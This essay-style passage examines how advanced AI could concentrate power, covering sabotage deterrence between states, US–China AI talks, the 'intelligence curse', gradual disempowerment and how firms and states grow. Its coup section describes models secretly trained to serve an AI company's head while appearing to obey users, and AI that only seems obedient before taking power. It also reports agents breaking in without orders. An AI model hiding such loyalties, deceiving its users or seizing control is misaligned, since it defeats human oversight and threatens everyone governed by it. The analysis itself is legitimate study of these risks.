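An incentive to unite against a leading state doesn't guarantee that coalitions will form. The Chinese states that Qin conquered had this incentive too, but they often fought one another instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) with the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés also had thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule, which makes the comparison more apt. Many countries that might balance against the United States today are its allies and use its chips and AI models, so they might side with the leader as well.

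A preventive attack is riskier. States usually have good reasons to avoid war, and Skaperdas lists several, including the destruction it causes and most people's dislike of large gambles. These reasons matter less to a side that expects to become much weaker. At m = 2 in the table, the weaker side's share falls from 40% to about 4% in three rounds. If it starts an all-out war at the beginning instead, it has a 31% chance of winning. Suppose the two sides own 100 units in total. Even if the war destroyed half of them, that chance would be worth about 15 units to the weaker side, compared with about 4 if it waited.

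A deal that permanently gave the weaker side 25 units would leave both sides better off than this war. But once the leader had pulled ahead, it could take the 25 back. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The same problem affects Aschenbrenner's proposal for what the United States should do once an American victory in AI is clear. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on its own AI. China would have to trust that promise just as it lost the ability to enforce it.

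Fear of a growing rival does not always lead to an attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. China was then poor and had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was less risky than attacking a major AI power would be today.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to stop any state from getting far enough ahead to dominate the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang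 think rivals could already do much of this, and recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear to one another and build large data centres away from cities.

In the contest function, the threat of sabotage would leave m as high as before but stop the leader from using success in one round to gain strength for the next. Some evidence suggests that AI projects are vulnerable. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list inputs that a rival could attack, including specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how much damage would stop a project, or for how long.

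Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the policy institute RAND questioned in 2025 whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, and such an attack is hard to miss. Under the sabotage proposal, it has to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's research might soon achieve. A breakthrough in an algorithm could look like ordinary work from outside, so a state might wait too long for proof, or act on a false alarm and start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

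Sabotage may also fail to stop progress. Developers save copies of models during training, so an interrupted run need not start over, and a government that expects attacks can spread its computers over many sites or put them underground. Supporters can answer that sabotage only has to slow a project enough that no rival falls hopelessly behind. This is more plausible while progress depends on huge, visible data centres than if a few protected ones were enough. The attacker must also accept the risk of retaliation by a nuclear power, and a threat to bomb American or Chinese territory over a training run may not be very believable.

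### Why belief in a single winner leads to a race

Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). A government that believes this has a strong reason to race, whether or not it is true.

The contest function can show how strong the reason is. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 100 units and cannot recover what they spend. If each makes its best choice given what the other does, each spends 100 × m ÷ 4, which is 12.5 units at m = 0.5, 25 at m = 1 and 50 at m = 2. In every case each state has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither spent anything. At m = 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Their spending depends on the m they expect, so a false belief that AI is decisive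 would cause as much waste as a true one. Such a belief also makes the prize seem larger, since the winner expects to gain control over far more than AI.

A state in a race can sacrifice safety as well as money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), model teams that can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The risk of disaster rises when the teams care more about beating one another and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut in precautions might decide the race, while a team unsure of its position has less to gain from the same cut. The model is stylised, and in a real crisis better information could equally calm a government that had overestimated its rival. Still, the result suggests that openness about safety methods is less risky than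 openness about who is ahead.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China are now competing in AI while negotiating about its dangers. Officials from both governments discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 and again in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

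Later that week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

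Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement could reduce the danger of a war started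 by machine error, but it would not stop a government from using AI to plan an attack that a person then approves.

The United States and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that frontier American AI companies were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks talks are difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts the most danger in roughly this situation.

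Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have increased. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted neither to strangle China nor to change its regime. He also said the United States insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. That balance can't also favour China, so a Chinese government that believed the winner in AI would win everything would have little reason to accept it.

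## Why have rulers had to share power, and does automation remove the reason?

A government that pulls ahead of its foreign rivals still depends on people at home. They pay its taxes, fight in its army and carry out its orders, and because they can refuse, they can ask for something in return. This has restrained even rulers who accepted no legal limits. A government that could get its revenue from machines and use them as soldiers and officials would have less reason to bargain with its people.

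### Bargains over taxes and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers came to share power largely because they were so often at war. Wars cost more than rulers could raise from their own estates, so they took money, food and men from their subjects. Subjects hid their goods, refused to pay or rebelled. Rulers often found it cheaper to give assemblies a say over taxes or let people take complaints to court than to crush every refusal. In Tilly's view, the resulting institutions were unplanned by-products of raising armies.

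For example, Charles I governed England for eleven years without Parliament, living on old royal revenues that did not need its consent. Then he went to war with the Scots, ran out of money and had to summon Parliament in 1640. By the end of 1641 he had accepted laws that required Parliament to meet at least every three years and banned the most hated of the taxes he had raised without it.

Rulers did not always bargain with everyone they needed. Merchants could move their money out of a ruler's reach, so rulers in trading regions had to negotiate with them. Russian rulers instead relied on landlords to supply soldiers, and in return let the landlords hold peasants as serfs. The peasants were just as necessary to the army, but they had no good way to withhold what the ruler needed.

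Tilly also noticed that many states that became independent in the twentieth century received weapons and training from a foreign patron, so their armies grew without any bargain with the population. He thought this helped explain why soldiers took over so many of these states. An army of machines would be another source of military strength that depends little on the population.

Technology has already changed how many soldiers rulers need. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew much larger once railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth century as precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful.

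Governments gave more people the vote and taxed the rich more heavily while armies were large. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, and the top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that conscription made heavy taxes on wealth seem fair, since the poor were already risking their lives. The link between mass armies and voting rights is weaker. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, and the Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million soldiers in the Second World War without giving them any real say in government.

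Governments' need for soldiers helped create citizens' rights, so the end of mass armies is a partial test of whether those rights survive without that need. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. The top US tax rate did fall, from 91% in 1963 to 28% in 1988, though for many reasons besides the army. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and full automation would remove those needs too.

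### How many people does a leader have to satisfy?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that every leader needs the support of a "winning coalition", the smallest group that can keep the leader in office. Their selectorate theory measures a ruler's dependence by the size of this group, which includes millions of voters in a democracy but may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party officials in a dictatorship. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as roads and clinics, which benefit everyone.

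Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and that spending it all on public goods would be worth $200 to each person in the country:

| Size of winning coalition | Cash per member | Value of public goods per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $200 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $200 |
| 5 million | $200 | $200 |
| 10 million | $100 | $200 |

A leader with a small coalition does best by paying its members. Once the coalition exceeds 5 million members, spending on roads and clinics wins more loyalty than handing out cash, so even a selfish leader would provide them.

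Loyalty also depends on the "selectorate", the larger pool from which a leader could draw supporters. Suppose a rival needs 1,000 supporters and picks them at random from 100,000 party members. Someone who helps the rival into power has a 1% chance of a place among them, worth $1 million, so deserting is worth about $10,000. The present leader can pay each supporter slightly more than that and keep almost $990 million. With a pool of 2,000, the chance would be 50% and the leader would have to pay each supporter about $500,000.

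Automation could shrink both the coalition and the pool. Suppose a ruler with robot soldiers needs only 10 engineers, and only 20 people in the country are qualified. By the same reasoning, each engineer would cost about $50 million, and all 10 together would take half the budget. The ruler would need fewer people but depend more on each of them, at least until AI could also do the engineers' jobs.

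The theory's logic is more convincing than its statistics. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that larger coalitions were associated with better government across many countries. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that most of these results disappear once the analysis properly adjusts for other features of democracy. Countries with large coalitions usually also have free newspapers and independent courts, so it is hard to tell which of the three improves government.

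### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from a source other than their people's work, in most cases oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Building schools adds little to such a state's revenue, and people who pay no tax have less to withhold from the government. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) treat these states as a preview of governments that get their revenue from AI.

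Autocracies with similar oil wealth have had very different results for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

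Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by the threats rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. On this account, rulers with oil money can neglect their people, and are tempted to when they are safe from revolt. AI could create both conditions by bringing in revenue and policing the population.

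Norway is the usual counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and the country has saved over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. When it discovered oil, it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubt that there is a general resource curse. Their *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

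Today's democracies resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea, because their institutions would be in place before the AI money arrived, as Norway's were before oil. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and Norway's police and soldiers are Norwegians. No country has ever needed almost nothing from its people, so we don't know whether a democracy would survive that.

### The intelligence curse

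Drago and Laine assume that AI and robots do nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. They also assume that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If machines do the work, the money comes from AI companies and their customers, and a government gains nothing by training children for jobs that no longer exist. People without incomes also have little to bargain with, so their threats are weaker.

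They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could run the ministries too, and it isn't used up as oil is. One warning sign would be governments getting a larger share of their revenue from corporate taxes. In 2022, these taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A rising corporate share would be ambiguous, though, since voters might have demanded it to pay for public benefits.

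Governments already spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue. Pensioners receive a large share of public money in rich democracies because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. Drago and Laine accept that incentives were only one cause of better treatment over the past few centuries. The others were Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, and AI would add to that wealth. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income.

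The money would exist, then, but whoever held it would still have to hand it over. Drago and Laine doubt that voters could force this, and cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which finds that the largest past reductions in inequality followed mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That record is less discouraging if the aim is a decent income for everyone, which costs the rich much less than equality would.

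### Losing influence without a takeover

In the intelligence curse, the people who own or govern AI gain what everyone else loses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the people at the top could lose control too. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without human work and judgement, which limits them to what people will accept. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence on people, so its importance is easy to miss.

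AI could weaken both kinds of influence without a sudden leap in ability or a plot by people or machines. A legislature might still meet after AI systems had taken over drafting its laws, forecasting their effects and interpreting them in court. Ministers would approve the results, but might no longer understand them well enough to choose differently. Governments would have good reasons to accept each step, because the systems would be cheaper and faster than officials, would not take bribes, and would help them keep up with rival states that were also automating.

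Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would move the problem to the state. Citizens would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government would gain leverage over them because they would live on its payments.

Alaska shows on a small scale that a payment politicians control is insecure, but that voters with a working democracy can defend it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court allowed it. His successor then won election on a promise of larger payments.

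*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by cutting the sales that pay for new AI, or by leading voters to demand restrictions while they still have the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profits on lobbying against such restrictions, and countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that don't. Both are plausible, but the companies might still lose the political fight over restrictions.

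### A state that is too strong or too weak

AI could also make governments too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and a population organised enough to restrain it. Without this balance, either the state becomes despotic or nobody can enforce the law. The argument requires only that AI strengthen one side much faster than the other, not that it replace all workers.

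Technology has shifted this balance before. Bullock and colleagues cite the political scientist Sam van Noort, who argues that manufacturing jobs made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which helped workers win democracy. If that is right, replacing factory workers with machines would remove an advantage that workers have had for over a century, even if the government still needed their taxes.

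A government with AGI could analyse every camera feed in real time and punish every minor offence. Many laws are bearable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly past stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Enforcing laws this strictly against people would give officials a reason to punish almost anyone they chose.

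Citizens could use AI as well, to hide payments, invent false identities or organise protests faster than officials could respond. Bullock and colleagues also suggest more constructive uses, such as AI representatives that study proposed laws and argue for each person's interests. But such help is only as independent as whoever supplies it. Citizens would be worse off than they believed if their representative quietly favoured its maker, or if the government could switch it off during a protest.

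Governments may be slow to use the AI systems they have. In one field trial that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the tax department followed up late and inconsistently. But police forces facing unrest have a stronger motive than tax officials to act on a system's findings.

### Does surveillance prevent protest?

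The best evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines records of nearly three million government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. It compares places over time and finds that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

Simply comparing places that bought more facial recognition with places that bought less can't show whether it reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Companies that won the contracts also produced nearly 50% more software over the following two years, including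 products for private customers, so the police purchases helped the industry grow.

The unrest figures rely on news reports, which may be more heavily censored where surveillance is closer. The study also concerns local unrest, so it cannot show whether facial recognition helped the national government survive. In November 2022 crowds in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later traced and questioned some of the protesters. Surveillance had made protest more dangerous, but protest could still be effective, and surveillance still depended on officers willing to go to protesters' homes.

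### Seizing a state with AI

Rulers have often had more to fear from their own officers than from crowds. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. But insiders also need people to follow them.

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after he announced it. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the government found other commanders who would.

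Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a few people, or even one, could take over a state without needing such cooperation. It assumes AI far more capable than any available in 2025, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

A head of state might openly demand AI systems that obey him personally. He would have a respectable argument, since he is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and soldiers are supposed to follow orders. Designers would have to decide what a military system does when he says an order is legal and a court says it is not, but they might leave this unresolved in a war or another emergency. A coup could succeed before robots had replaced the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

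AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve him secretly while appearing to obey its users. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on until systems with the same loyalty were running in ministries and the army. Forethought judged that this would be very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because it would take a lot of work by skilled staff. Automating the research would remove the staff who might notice, although better tools for inspecting models could make the loyalty easier to find.

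Exclusive access to the best AI is dangerous even if the army has no robots. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress sped up, those months could give them a huge lead in capability. A small group with far better systems than anyone else might use them to break into military networks, develop weapons secretly or find weaknesses in a constitution. Wider access would let others use similar systems to detect and oppose such efforts.

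Drago and Laine are less sure that automated armies make coups easier. Fewer people would have to agree to a coup, but software can restrict who may give which orders more strictly than military custom does. A country that built those restrictions well could be safer than one with human soldiers, but if it built them badly, it might not find out until someone exploited the flaw.

Generals, judges, legislators and wealthy owners would lose from a takeover by one person. 80,000 Hours expects such people, together with voters and the media, to defend their position hard if they can tell what is happening, and notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. But these groups face the same difficulty as Qin's rivals, since each could try to make a private deal with the likely winner. They could more easily resist a sudden, visible coup than a slow transfer of authority to systems that one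 person controls.

Unreliable AI may also deter people from seizing power. 80,000 Hours points out that power-seekers would hesitate to use systems that might turn on them. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a usurper would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control. In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face without orders, which should worry any would-be dictator. But the risk deters only a usurper who recognises it. Forethought notes that someone could stage a successful coup with AI that merely seemed obedient, and the AI could take power later.

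If the systems did stay obedient, the new ruler could then replace the supporters who had helped him. In selectorate theory, this means his winning coalition could shrink to himself. The regime might also outlast him, because AI systems could keep enforcing his wishes after his death, whereas past dictators had to rely on human successors with aims of their own.

### Would rivalry still reward good treatment?

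Rivalry between states has sometimes helped the people who live in them. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships that each faced a hostile neighbour and needed skilled workers and loyal soldiers. Both invested heavily in education, and both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s. Kulveit and colleagues regard this investment as a substantial cause of the change. People could also move to a better-governed country and take their skills and savings with them, so a government that treated them badly risked losing both.

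Much of this would stop working if people's skills no longer added to national strength. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". In Levine and Modica's account of conquest, war similarly favours states that extract a lot from their people. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

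A country that spends more on its people and invests less would fall further behind its rivals when growth is fast. Suppose two countries start out equal. The first invests half its output and grows 20% a year, while the second moves a tenth of its output from investment to spending on its people and grows 16%. After 20 years the first economy is almost twice the size of the second. If the same choice meant growth of 3% and 2.4%, the gap would be only about 12%. The second country might lose less than this if contented citizens were less likely to sabotage data centres or help a foreign enemy.

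A nuclear-armed country with half its rival's output could probably still deter an invasion, so it would be free to look after its people. If it expected AI to overcome its deterrent, it might instead automate its army before deciding who should control it.

Rivalry between states would still benefit ordinary people in at least one way even if nobody needed their labour, because dissidents could flee abroad and other governments could publicise abuses. A single dominant state could be as generous as it liked because it would have no competitor to keep up with, but its people would depend on it choosing to be generous, since they would have no other country to go to.

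## What has limited how much one state or firm can manage?

A state or firm that conquers or buys up its rivals still has to run what it has gained, and this usually gets harder as it grows. People in distant regions want different laws, news reaches the centre late, and local managers pursue their own interests. These difficulties help explain why the world has nearly 200 countries and many millions of firms. AI could ease some of these difficulties, but it could also help small countries and firms manage on their own.

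### The size of countries

Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, describe a trade-off in the size of countries. Defence, courts and a currency cost less per person when more taxpayers share them. But everyone in a country has to live under the same laws and foreign policy, and larger populations usually disagree about them more. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, points out that varied tastes don't cause this problem in private life, where people who like different food can buy different food.

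In the invented example below, public goods cost the government $100 billion a year whatever the population. Living under policies that suit other people costs each citizen the equivalent of $100 a year for every 10 million people in the country.

| Population | Tax per person | Cost of disagreement per person | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
| 50 million | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
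| 100 million | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 200 million | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The best size for a country in this example is 100 million people, and AI could move it in either direction. If automated administration cut the cost of public goods to $25 billion, the best size would fall to 50 million, because small countries could afford a full set of services. If AI instead cut the cost of disagreement by three quarters, for example by translating every official document and adapting schools to each region, the best size would rise to 200 million. Translation would do little to reduce disagreement about war or religious law, where a single decision binds everyone.

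Free trade reduces the economic disadvantage of being a small country, because its firms can sell to the whole world rather than only to a small home market. Alesina and Spolaore's model therefore predicts more countries as economies become more integrated. Foreign threats favour larger countries, because a bigger population can share the cost of defence. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today while trade barriers fell, though the end of colonial rule accounts for much of that increase.

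Small countries lose little by being small if they can buy advanced AI as freely as they buy cars. But if the leading states restrict sales, as the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, a country may need its own chip factories, power stations and data centres, which only large countries or blocs could afford.

The model also predicts that democratisation leads to secessions, since autocrats can keep regions whose people would vote to leave. Disagreement limits a state's size only if the people who disagree can cause trouble, and a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from them. Democracies could pay unhappy regions to stay, but Spolaore finds that such payments have been rare. Promises to pay may not be credible, and the payments can require poor regions to subsidise rich ones.

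Alesina and Spolaore conclude that voting produces more countries than would be best for everyone. David Friedman, in a review for the Independent Institute, argues that changing their assumption about how much people far from the centre suffer would reverse this result. The trade-off doesn't depend on their conclusion.

### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything through a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each deal. They also can't say in advance exactly what they will want from a long contract. Firms can instead hire employees, who agree to follow instructions within certain limits, so one contract replaces many.

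Coase then had to explain why one giant firm does not produce everything. His main answer, as Dourado summarises it in a blog post on the essay, is that directing resources gets harder as a firm has more of them. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. For example, a furniture maker might pay $100 for each delivery, including the time it spends finding and checking a haulier. If it can make deliveries with its own van for $90, it will buy one. As it adds vans and drivers, its manager makes more mistakes, and the firm stops expanding once the next delivery would cost $100.

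Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives one reason why central direction gets harder as there is more to manage. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought a well-informed planning board could run a whole economy. Hayek objected that much of the necessary knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. This knowledge changes constantly, and the people who have it often cannot put it into words. Prices let them act on it without explaining it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users economise on tin without needing to know why.

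Subordinates also have their own aims, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. A branch manager may exaggerate how many staff she needs or hide bad news. In early modern France, officials who had bought their posts pocketed tax revenue. Oliver Williamson showed in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) how small losses of control build up across layers. If everyone directs ten people, a chief executive needs six layers below her to reach a million workers. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, the bottom layer carries out only 53% of what she intended, compared with 94% if each layer carries out 99%.

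An actor can dominate others without managing them closely. Around 1900, roughly 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service administered British India, which had close to 300 million people including the princely states. Britain left many local matters to Indian princes, landlords and junior officials, and had to keep enough of them on its side. A dominant state could likewise leave firms and prices alone and control only the weapons, courts and computing power that others would need to resist it, so the limits on management might do little to stop it.

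### The case that AI favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can own, and can process far more of that data than human managers can. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, gives an example of local knowledge being captured as data. An AI assistant trained on customer-support conversations spread the best agents' habits to the others, and the average agent resolved 15% more problems per hour.

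Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a café chain with a head office and two local managers. All three choose how much effort to put into the business, knowing that they will bargain over the proceeds later. A manager who owns her café could earn something even if the bargaining failed, so she has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only she can hold that knowledge and the café is useless without it, giving head office ownership weakens her incentive without strengthening its own, so local ownership always produces more in total.

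Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, head office can own it along with the café. The outcome then depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of her effort's value with head office that she could obtain alone. The model's bargaining rule gives a weight of one sixth to what a manager and head office can produce as a pair, and one half to what she can produce alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

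λ ÷ 6 > 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, central direction would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could obtain nothing on her own, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can be better even below this threshold, because it also strengthens head office's incentives.

Head office may not be able to keep track of every café, however. With N similar cafés, of which it can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

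λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α of one fifth, central ownership is worthwhile only if the gain from coordination, λ, exceeds about 12 when head office can coordinate 10 cafés (K = 10), 2.4 when it can coordinate 50, and 1.2 when it can coordinate all of them. AI raises K, so central ownership becomes worthwhile even when the gains from coordination are small. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

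They accept that people still know things AI misses, particularly in rare situations with little data, but expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Knowledge is also harder to use well than to record. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) reviews earlier research on how organisations share expertise and finds that, to use someone's expertise, people often need the context in which it was developed.

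Getting new knowledge is a harder problem for a central owner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Codifier's Curse" for the way employees' solutions to problems become capital that can later replace them. Employees who foresee this have a reason to keep what they know to themselves. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, so AI advice that replaces their effort can deplete this shared knowledge. If a head office took over its managers' knowledge and dismissed them, that knowledge might be out of date after a few years.

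Whole economies are harder to centralise than café chains. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) notes that central planning has usually done worse than markets at innovating and reacting to rapid change. He also takes seriously Hayek's claim that some knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". If Hayek is right, a planner with more computing power would still lack that knowledge.

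### The case that AI favours smaller firms

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers cannot make deals with each other without head office. AI may make such deals much easier. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), consider AI agents that find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. In Coase's account, firms are worthwhile because these tasks are costly. An agent can also negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once and wait months for a good offer, since its time costs almost nothing.

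Coase's rule implies that firms will shrink if the cost of buying outside falls faster than the cost of organising inside. Shahidi and colleagues say only that the boundary between making and buying will shift, not that firms will shrink. AI agents could also clog markets, as when employers receive so many AI-written applications that they struggle to pick the right candidate. Contrary to many economists' expectations, the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, partly because sellers found ways to make prices hard to compare.

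Small firms might also depend on whoever supplies their agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent may work better on that platform, but it can steer users towards the platform's preferred deals and make leaving harder. If thousands of independent shops all bought and sold through one company's agents, they would have less power than one would expect from their number.

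*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. Much of a franchise's expertise in marketing and supply chains is at head office, while the local work is often already written down in a manual. With good enough AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that this can happen, but think central control will still prevail where branches depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's argument holds only if many people have access to capable AI, which depends partly on how concentrated AI developers become.

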